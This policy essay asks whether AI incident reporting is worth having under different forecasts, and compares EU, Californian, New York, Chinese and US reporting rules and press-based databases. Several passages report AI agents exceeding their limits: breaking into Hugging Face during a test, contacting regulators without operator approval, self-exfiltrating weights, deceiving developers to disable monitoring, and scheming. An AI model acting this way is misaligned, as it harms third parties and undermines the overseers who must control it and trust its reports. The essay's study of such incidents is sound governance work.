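# AI incident reporting: is it worth having whether AI stays ordinary or becomes transformative?

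## What is AI incident reporting, and what does it mean to judge it across forecasts?

AI incident reporting is the practice of reporting to an authority or a shared database that an AI system has caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted outside the limits its operator set. Airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals have long reported failures in this way. The practice is new for AI. A few governments now require reports from certain companies, and several private databases collect cases from the press and the public. Most people who write about AI governance favour reporting, but they disagree sharply about what AI will become, and a reporting system that suits one future may work badly in another.

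AI incidents vary widely. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, describes an Atlanta man who spent ten days in jail after a faulty facial-recognition match tied him to a handbag theft in Louisiana. He lost thousands of dollars, and investigators cleared him only when they noticed a small mole on the real suspect's face. At the other end of the range, in July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), an audit of 22 events in which agents got past their limits, quotes OpenAI's list of causes: the test contained impossible tasks, the models persisted over long stretches, and they sent one another messages.

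One office might receive both reports. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers a template meant for every sector and jurisdiction. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a shared reporting office that already works this way. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each to the agency that deals with it. It is much less obvious that one set of rules could handle the jailed man and the runaway agents equally well.

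### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives a similar definition, which covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The wrongful arrest is clearly an AI incident under this definition.

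A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Wei and Heim's example is a system that makes a political deepfake for a user, which social media platforms take down before it spreads. They use "hazard" to mean a condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm, such as a dangerous skill that testers find in an unreleased model. Once the developer releases the model, the hazard is in an environment where it can hurt someone, which Wei and Heim call a "situation". The distinction matters because actual or narrowly avoided harm can draw attention to an incident, whereas people find a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone only if they test for it.

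Others define these terms differently. The OECD calls a potentially harmful event an "AI hazard", so the deleted deepfake is a hazard in its terms and a near miss in Wei and Heim's. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, counts near harm as an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared these definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found no agreement on whether "incident" includes harm that did not occur. The statutes use different definitions again.

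A control incident is an event in which an AI system, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is harmed. The Hugging Face breach had an outside victim, but some control incidents do not. The audit of 22 events includes a case from the system card (the developer's published safety document) for Anthropic's Claude 4, in which the agent contacted regulators and the media on its own initiative, without its operator's approval. A definition based on harm has no obvious place for this case. It counts as a near miss only if someone judges that harm could have followed, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about that.

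A practical reason to care about events that hurt nobody is that they are much more common than events that do. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI failures follow similar proportions.

### Seven choices in building a reporting system

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine American industries, from dams to pharmaceuticals, and identified seven choices that anyone building a reporting system has to make. The table's second column lists their options for each choice. The last two columns give illustrative examples of plausible choices for an office that wanted to hear about the wrongful arrest and for one that wanted to hear about the breach.

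| Choice | Options | For the wrongful arrest | For the agents' breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm | Accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies or governments; to a company, a database or an agency | The arrested man, to a regulator | The developer, to a government office with technical staff |
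| Type of event | Safety, rights or security | Rights | Safety |
| How far the risk materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Harm events only | Near misses and harm events |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary, since the reporter is the victim | Mandatory, with a penalty for silence |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Open |
| Action after the report | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit, or regulatory action | Regulatory action | Audit, then sharing the findings with other developers |

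The columns differ in almost every row. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them for it. American aviation deals with this by splitting the work. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but it has NASA, which does not regulate them, run its confidential reporting scheme. An AI office that took in both kinds of case might need two separate reporting channels, and perhaps two sets of staff.

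Proposals for AI reporting have often skipped these questions. Of 30 articles Wei and Heim coded against their seven dimensions, only three addressed all seven. Twenty-one did not discuss whether the reporter would be anonymous, and 18 did not settle whether reporting would be compulsory. Many writers who support "incident reporting" have therefore only partly specified the system they have in mind.

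### The chain from event to lesson

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes incident reporting from two activities it is easily confused with. Incident reporting is a one-way formal notice to an authority, made after the event and within a set time. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Incident response means containing a failure and recovering from it.

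Incident reporting makes future incidents less likely only if six steps happen. Someone has to notice the incident, recognise it as reportable, and report it. Then someone has to investigate, correct the fault, and share the lesson with others who might repeat it. Each of these steps is known to fail, in AI or in other fields.

Incidents can be hard to notice, even for companies that watch their own systems closely. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Whether an event is recognized as reportable also depends on how the rules are worded. When some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, companies didn't report breaches even where thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim describe work that found consumer complaints about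 data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

People also tend to report problems to the business they dealt with rather than to the government. In a European Commission poll, consumers who had trouble with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time, and a government agency only 10% of the time. Investigations can stall because basic facts are missing. For nine of the 22 events in the control-incident audit, it is unclear from the published reports whether the agent could have finished its task by permitted means. Without knowing that, it is hard to tell whether the agent broke its limits because it couldn't finish the task within them or for some other reason. As for correction, the NIST presenters listed as a common pitfall the assumption that a duty to report can replace the capacity to respond. Lessons are also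 hard to share when the reporting system is fragmented. Twenty-two US federal agencies run at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap, and Wei and Heim treat this as a warning for AI.

Some arithmetic shows what this does to the total. Suppose each link holds four times in five, a respectable rate for any one of them. The chance that all six hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26,

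so roughly three events in four teach nobody anything. If the reporting link holds only one time in ten, as the consumer poll might suggest for reports from the public to government, the total drops to about 0.03. At that point it makes little sense to spend money on better investigators. Doubling the reporting rate to two in ten would double the output of the whole system, while perfect investigation would raise it by only a quarter.

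These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that success at one link does not change the odds at the next. Real links are surely correlated, because a spectacular failure is easy to notice, hard to hide and likely to attract an inquiry. Suppose half of all events are loud and pass every link with certainty, while the other half are quiet and pass each link with probability 0.6. The average at every link is still 0.8, yet about 52% of events now get through. Nearly all of those are loud, and the chance that anyone learns from a quiet event is less than 5%. If warnings of something worse would show up first in quiet events, the higher overall rate is not much comfort.

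### Three futures

How much AI incident reporting matters depends on what AI becomes, and informed people disagree widely about that. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out one view. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, hold a very different one. The two groups compared their views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in late 2025. Kokotajlo gave a median date of 2030 for "strong AGI", Larsen 2033 and Lifland 2035, meaning systems that do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. Those dates were two to four years later than their estimates in April. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that for at least the next 50 years there would be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI.

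In the normal-technology scenario, AI spreads over decades, at the pace of institutions, and its harms resemble those of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as normal, so the term doesn't imply that AI stays trivial. They argue that firms, professions and laws take a long time to reorganise around a new tool. Electric dynamos had little effect on measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about entrenched discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, inequality and surveillance. They regard catastrophe from AI that defies its makers as speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero. The wrongful arrest is a typical incident in this scenario, where the same kind of failure recurs in different places and there is time to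 learn from it.

In the gradual transformative scenario, AI changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution within years, but warnings accumulate for a long time before the gravest harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives one example of such harm, in which people depend on AI for so long that they lose skills, lose control over infrastructure, or can no longer agree to switch the systems off. Incident reporting may miss this kind of harm even with a long warning period, because slow compromise of an institution may never produce a discrete event to investigate, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out. Outsiders can sometimes still detect a trend. That paper cites the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the think tank CLTR, which searched more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts that users had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It found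 698 credible incidents related to scheming (roughly, an AI system covertly working against what its users or operators want), and the monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. Some of that rise could come from changes in what people choose to post, so it is weaker evidence than a count from a fixed sample would be.

In the fast transformative scenario, the same scale of change comes with little warning. The *AI 2027* camp expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI systems fully automate AI research, and companies could make much of that progress internally before outsiders saw the results. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes how danger might come from a system that works to undermine human control, or from many agents interacting faster than people can oversee them. A report that arrives two weeks after such an incident may be too late to help.

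The six-link chain performs very differently across these futures because they allow different numbers of chances to learn. Suppose each occurrence of a failure has an independent 26% chance of teaching its lesson. If the failure recurs ten times, the chance that at least one occurrence teaches it is about 95%. If only two warnings precede the disaster, the chance is about 46%. A sloppy reporting system can therefore do fairly well in the normal-technology scenario, where failures keep recurring, but it can't rely on that repetition in the fast scenario.

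### Regret, and the test

One way to choose a policy under this much disagreement is to assign each future a probability and maximise the expected benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that for AI risk, on the ground that nobody has a class of similar past events, or a reliable model, from which to derive the probabilities. Regret offers a way round them. It is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available policy for the scenario that came true:

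regret = value of the best policy in that scenario − value of the chosen policy in that scenario.

A low-regret policy has small regret in every scenario taken seriously. Someone must still decide which scenarios to take seriously, which is a crude judgement of probability, and estimate what each policy would be worth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt those estimates too, because even the direction of the effect is unclear for many AI policies.

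A policy can be worth its cost and still have high regret, which is the gap between its net benefit and that of the best possible system. Suppose a cheap public complaints line yields 9 units of benefit, net of costs, in the normal-technology scenario, where the best possible system would yield 10. Its regret is 1. If the same line yields 5 units in the fast scenario, where the best system would yield 100, its regret is 95, even though its benefits still exceed its costs.

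Both camps already favour reporting in general terms. Narayanan and Kapoor list "adverse event reporting requirements" among their "no regret" policies, meaning policies that would help whatever AI becomes, though they don't formally define the phrase. In the joint Asterisk essay, the two sides agree that information about safety incidents should flow quickly from companies to the public. This agreement carries some weight because the two sides differ on so much else, but it was also easy to reach, since neither essay estimates the costs of reporting or chooses among the seven design options. Wei and Heim do work through the options, but they did not carry out a full cost-benefit analysis, and they acknowledge that other measures might achieve the same goals better.

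The test for AI incident reporting therefore has two parts. First, reporting must be better than no reporting in each of the three scenarios. Second, a single design must keep regret low across all of them. If no design does, governments must either bet on a forecast or build a system they can change as the evidence comes in.

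## What must be reported today, and to whom?

No jurisdiction yet has a single reporting system that would cover both the wrongful arrest in Atlanta and the agents' breach of Hugging Face. The European Union's laws come closest, but it has postponed the rules that would cover the arrest. California has required reports from the developers of the largest models since January 2026, and New York will require them from 1 January 2027. China sets very short deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents, which include some AI failures. The White House told developers in October 2026 that they must disclose incidents, but Congress has not passed a law requiring it.

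Most other countries seem to have less than this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

The table shows the reporting rules as of December 2026. The trigger is the condition that makes an event reportable. The last two rows are not law.

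| Rule and status | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Receiver | Publicity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73; high-risk rules start December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Confidential by default | Each member state sets its own |
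| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice; in force since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same four harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential by default | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
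| California, SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, any appropriate authority | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
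| New York, RAISE Act; in force from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Close to California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures; in force since November 2025 | Network operators, including AI services | Cybersecurity incidents graded "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Cyberspace authorities; for critical infrastructure, the sector regulator and police | No duty to publish | Under existing cybersecurity law, with leniency possible for prompt reporters |
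| US task force statement, October 2026; no statute behind it | AI developers | Incidents involving their models, undefined | Immediately | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Unspecified consequences |
| Moran's federal bill, June 2026; not enacted | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days; Commerce tells Congress of the gravest within 48 hours | Secretary of Commerce | Protection for sensitive information | None in Moran's announcement |

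### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets separate reporting duties for AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, and for the general-purpose models they may run on.

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Providers of these systems must report any "serious incident", meaning a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the four harms in the table. For example, if an ambulance dispatcher follows an AI system's wrong assessment of an emergency call and the caller dies, the provider must report it. The provider doesn't have to report the error if the dispatcher notices it in time, because the definition excludes near misses.

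Article 73 requires providers to report as soon as they establish a likely causal link between the system and the harm, and no later than 15 days after they learn of the incident. They may send an incomplete report first. They must then investigate, and they may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until they have informed the authorities. Once notified, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. The article therefore supports several of the steps from event to lesson, not just notification.

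Very little of this applies in practice yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that it moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements, but it has little to apply to until systems start to count as high-risk. The European Commission published draft guidelines on Article 73 in September 2025 and took comments until November. It is unclear whether a final version has replaced them.

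The duty for general-purpose models is already in force. Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026.

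"Without undue delay" is vague, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets specific deadlines. A company that signs the Code promises a first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for a serious injury or any other reportable harm. It also promises updates at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, are still bound by Article 55 and must show compliance some other way.

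The five-day category matters most for control incidents. The Code's examples of a serious cybersecurity breach include the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights outside the developer's control. Neither has to injure anyone to count. But if an agent evades oversight without breaching security or causing one of the four harms, the incident still does not clearly fit the European definition.

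### California's four kinds of incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident". In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the term has four limbs:

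1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, modifies them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results from the materialisation of a "catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

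A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. On the natural reading, the second limb applies only once harm on this scale has happened, so it would not cover an autonomous cyberattack that cost a hospital group $200 million.

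The first and third limbs still require harm, but much less of it, since any bodily injury is enough. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the first limb would not require its developer to report the theft to California until someone was hurt. The third limb depends on "loss of control", which the statute does not define.

Only the fourth limb includes events in which nobody is harmed, so it comes closest to covering control incidents. It is also the hardest to satisfy. The model must deceive, so an agent that openly ignores its limits does not qualify. The deception must be aimed at the developer, which excludes a model that deceives a customer. The incident must also demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer makes that judgement first and largely alone.

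The exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question. Suppose a developer tests whether its model will disable a monitoring tool, and the model secretly does so. The developer does not have to report this, because the test was designed to elicit it. If the model secretly disables the same tool during a test of its programming skill, the exclusion does not apply, and the developer must report it if the other conditions hold. The exclusion also applies only to the fourth limb, so if a person is injured during a test, the first three limbs apply as usual.

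Some exclusion of this kind makes sense, because without one the developers who searched hardest for deception would file the most reports and look the most dangerous. But it also means that California may not be told about worrying behaviour at the stage when developers are most likely to find it. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must separately send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. These summaries narrow the gap somewhat, but they need not describe any particular event.

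Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so it doesn't make any other events reportable.

The state requires a report to include only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the codified section reproduced by Counsel Stack. The report need not include the cause or the remedy. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, which must review those from developers and may review those from the public. The statute does not require the agency to investigate.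 Its page for the scheme, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal that developers and the public can use.

The public will learn little about individual cases. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, although the agency and the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From 1 January 2027, the agency must produce a yearly anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without trade secrets or security-sensitive details. If very few incidents meet the definition, even an anonymised summary could reveal which company was involved.

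In California, a large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A smaller company with a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no civil penalty under the Act for failing to do so, so its reporting is not fully mandatory. The $1 million maximum is modest even for large companies. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine under Article 55 would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

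The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and yearly after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review does not have to cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which determines which events must be reported, so if that definition turns out to be too narrow, the legislature will have to find out some other way.

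### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began broader than California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report stolen weights, failures of their controls, and models acting autonomously without a user's request, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought its definitions close to California's.

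New York kept its deadline, so large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. New York's reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, which has more experience of supervising companies than a disaster agency does. A developer working in both states may have to report the same event to both, with New York's report due first.

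*United States*, a survey of the emerging American rules by the lawyer Tam, describes annual independent compliance audits under Illinois's SB 315, starting in 2028. It is safer to treat SB 315 as an audit law than to assume that it repeats California's reporting duty. Audits could still help with reporting, because an auditor with access to a company's records may find an incident that the company failed to recognise or chose not to report.

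### China

China's reporting duties come mainly from cybersecurity law. The Cyberspace Administration of China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to network operators, a term wide enough to include companies that offer AI services over the internet. The measures cover attacks, software faults and other events that damage networks, information systems or data. Officials grade incidents by severity, and operators must report those in the second-lowest of four grades, "relatively major", or above. A leak of a million people's personal data would reach that grade.

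The deadlines are by far the shortest in the table. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, and most private operators have four. An operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. This resembles a safe harbour, which is a legal promise not to use a timely and candid report against the person who made it. It is weaker because the authorities can choose whether to be lenient.

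The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services (2023) impose a second duty, which covers illegal content. A provider that discovers such content must stop it, correct the problem (for instance by retraining the model), and report to the authorities. The measures don't set a deadline in hours. Neither duty is designed specifically for a model that evades its developer's oversight. The cybersecurity measures could apply if an agent broke into another company's servers, because of the damage to the network, but probably not if it deceived its own developer and damaged nothing.

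### Washington's duty without a statute

No federal statute requires AI developers to report incidents. Tam identifies several bipartisan proposals in Congress that would require incident reporting, audits and testing before release, but none has become law.

The proposal most directly about reporting is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in June 2026. According to his announcement, printed in the Gladewater Mirror, the Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of those models would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. In the most serious cases, such as evidence that a model can improve itself autonomously, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees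 within 48 hours.

Moran's bill would require developers to report much more than California's law does. They would have to report a model that tried to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, even if it used no deception and no one was hurt. They would have to report stolen weights even if no injury had followed. They would also have to report dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to attack critical infrastructure, before anyone had used them, so the bill covers what Wei and Heim call hazards. It could produce a great many reports, depending largely on the reporting thresholds, which Commerce would set after consulting developers, researchers and security officials.

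The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Moran or someone else would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the party is keen to investigate AI companies but hasn't settled how to organise the work, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster.

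The White House has demanded incident reports without a statute to back the demand. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who advise him on AI, responded that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). Its leaders added that they would not tolerate delayed notification. They did not define an incident, name an office to receive reports or specify a punishment.

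The task force began to fill in the first two of these at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. It assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the officials did not discuss any new laws or rules. Two days later, though, the chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, pointed to the visa applications to explain why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The task force's recommendations are due 120 days after it started work, which is early February 2027 if the count runs from Trump's announcement on 4 October, or mid-February if it runs from the first meeting.

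Since then, the task force has made reporting sound less mandatory. At its meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Officials also discussed how to get companies to report incidents without fear of legal consequences.

Accounts differ on who would receive that protection. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian newspaper's report of Bloomberg's coverage, cites an unnamed official as saying that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* says the relief is for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. Geller's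 version seems more likely, because he quotes a statement about organisations that had reasonable protections until recently, which describes victims, and CNA also mentions operators of critical infrastructure. Relief for victims would help the government learn about attacks from the outside, while relief for developers would give a safe harbour to the companies whose agents carried out the attacks.

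The task force met again on 3 December, with six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones it lists concerns reporting incidents to the government. The Justice Department has a task force with a similar name, but it coordinates prosecutions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Its notification rules are for government lawyers, and developers do not report to it.

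Michael's standards could become legally binding through California law, even if Congress does nothing. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or even a voluntary guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules, if the federal standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and it violates California law if it fails to do so. California might no longer receive reports from developers that make this choice.

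### Databases and voluntary exchange

Beyond the reports the law requires, public information about AI failures comes mostly from public databases. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, usually with a link to a news story. Its editors decide whether the event qualifies and group all reports of it under one entry. This works well for the wrongful arrest, because the victim had good reason to speak and local journalists could check the story against court records, but poorly for anything that happened inside a company. The number of entries also rises when journalists take more interest in AI, so the count alone can't show whether AI is failing more often.

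The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan news articles from around the world, pick out those that describe AI incidents or hazards, and group them by event. It can process far more material than human editors could, but it misclassifies some of it and is just as dependent on the press. Neither project can require a company to share its logs, so their entries often lack the cause of the failure.

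The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, has 29 criteria, including the type of harm, who suffered it, and the system and task involved. Only seven are compulsory for those who use the template, which keeps the burden low but means that two complete reports may share little beyond the basics. The framework creates no duty to report, and it will produce comparable data only if regulators base their forms on it. California's form, with four items, already covers much less.

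Some developers share information with one another that journalists cannot see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A developer that discovers a new way to defeat a safeguard can warn its competitors before anyone uses the same method against them, whereas public databases are too slow to give such a warning.

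The Forum's exchange is closed to the public, its members decide what to share, and developers outside the Forum do not take part. It is also not meant for cases like the wrongful arrest, which harm one person's rights. Neither the exchange nor the press-based databases capture a control incident that a developer keeps to itself. Reuters noted in the November report carried by CNA that OpenAI and other companies had disclosed several escapes by their agents only weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

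## What does reporting achieve if AI stays a normal technology?

If AI stays a normal technology, failures will recur, so a reporting system will have many chances to learn from each kind. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect this future, argue that AI's risks are too hard to identify before people use it for policies based on advance risk analysis or precaution to work well. They think legal liability works better, but courts struggle to establish what caused a harm, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful development. They therefore favour resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. A resilient health service, for example, plans for some of its diagnostic software to fail, so that staff notice early and fewer patients suffer.

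Their other main goal is to reduce uncertainty. They expect the rival camps to keep disagreeing about AI's future, so they want governments to fund and require evidence about how people use AI and how it fails. They also want governments to count that evidence as a benefit of any policy that produces it. Incident reporting serves both goals. A report of a software failure at one hospital can protect patients at the next hospital to buy the same software, and a few years of reports could show which of the feared harms are common.

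Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that whether an AI capability causes harm depends on context that the model often lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. If they are right, hospitals, police forces, banks and employers will see much of the harm before developers do. California and New York require reports only from developers, so their laws would miss most of what matters in this scenario.

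An office that receives reports can count them to detect that a harm is becoming more common, or it can study individual cases to find out why they happened.

### Counting reports

Suppose an AI product causes 100 harms of one kind every month, and then a software update doubles that to 200. The office sees only the reports, which vary in number by chance from month to month. It therefore sets an alarm to go off when reports reach a number that would be rare in a normal month. The table compares an office that hears about 2% of the harms with one that hears about 20%.

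| Share of harms reported | Average reports a month, before and after | Alarm set at | False alarms in normal months | Alarms in months after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2, then 4 | 6 reports | about 2% | about 21% |
| 20% | 20, then 40 | 30 reports | about 2% | about 95% |

More reports make a real increase easier to detect because chance variation grows more slowly than the count. Typical variation is about the square root of the average, or 1.4 reports when the average is 2 and 4.5 when it is 20. A rise from 2 to 4 is only slightly larger than typical variation, while a rise from 20 to 40 is more than four times typical variation. The office with few reports would wait nearly five months on average for its alarm, and the other office would wait just over one month. If someone fixed the product as soon as the alarm sounded, the longer wait would mean about 360 additional harms.

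An office with few reports can partly make up for this by counting them over six months, when it expects 12 before the update and 24 after it. An alarm set at 20 reports then catches the rise about 82% of the time, still with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. But this works only if the product stays much the same for six months, and developers update many AI products more often than that.

All these percentages assume that reports follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k reports in a month is

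P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

and the chance of an alarm is the sum of these probabilities for every k at or above the threshold. A Poisson count has a variance (the square of its typical variation) equal to its average.

Real reports tend to come in clusters. One faulty update can hurt many people in the same week, and a news story can prompt people to report things that happened to them months earlier. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the Poisson assumption on press-based data about automated vehicles and deepfakes. They found that the variance was 12 to 14 times the average, so they switched to the negative binomial distribution, which allows for clustering. If the reports in the 20% example had a variance 12 times their average, the alarm at 30 would sound falsely in about 22% of normal months. The office could raise the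 threshold, but it would then miss more real rises.

Even a perfect statistical model would leave a more basic problem, because the number of reports depends on three things at once:

reports = uses of the product × harms per use × share of harms reported.

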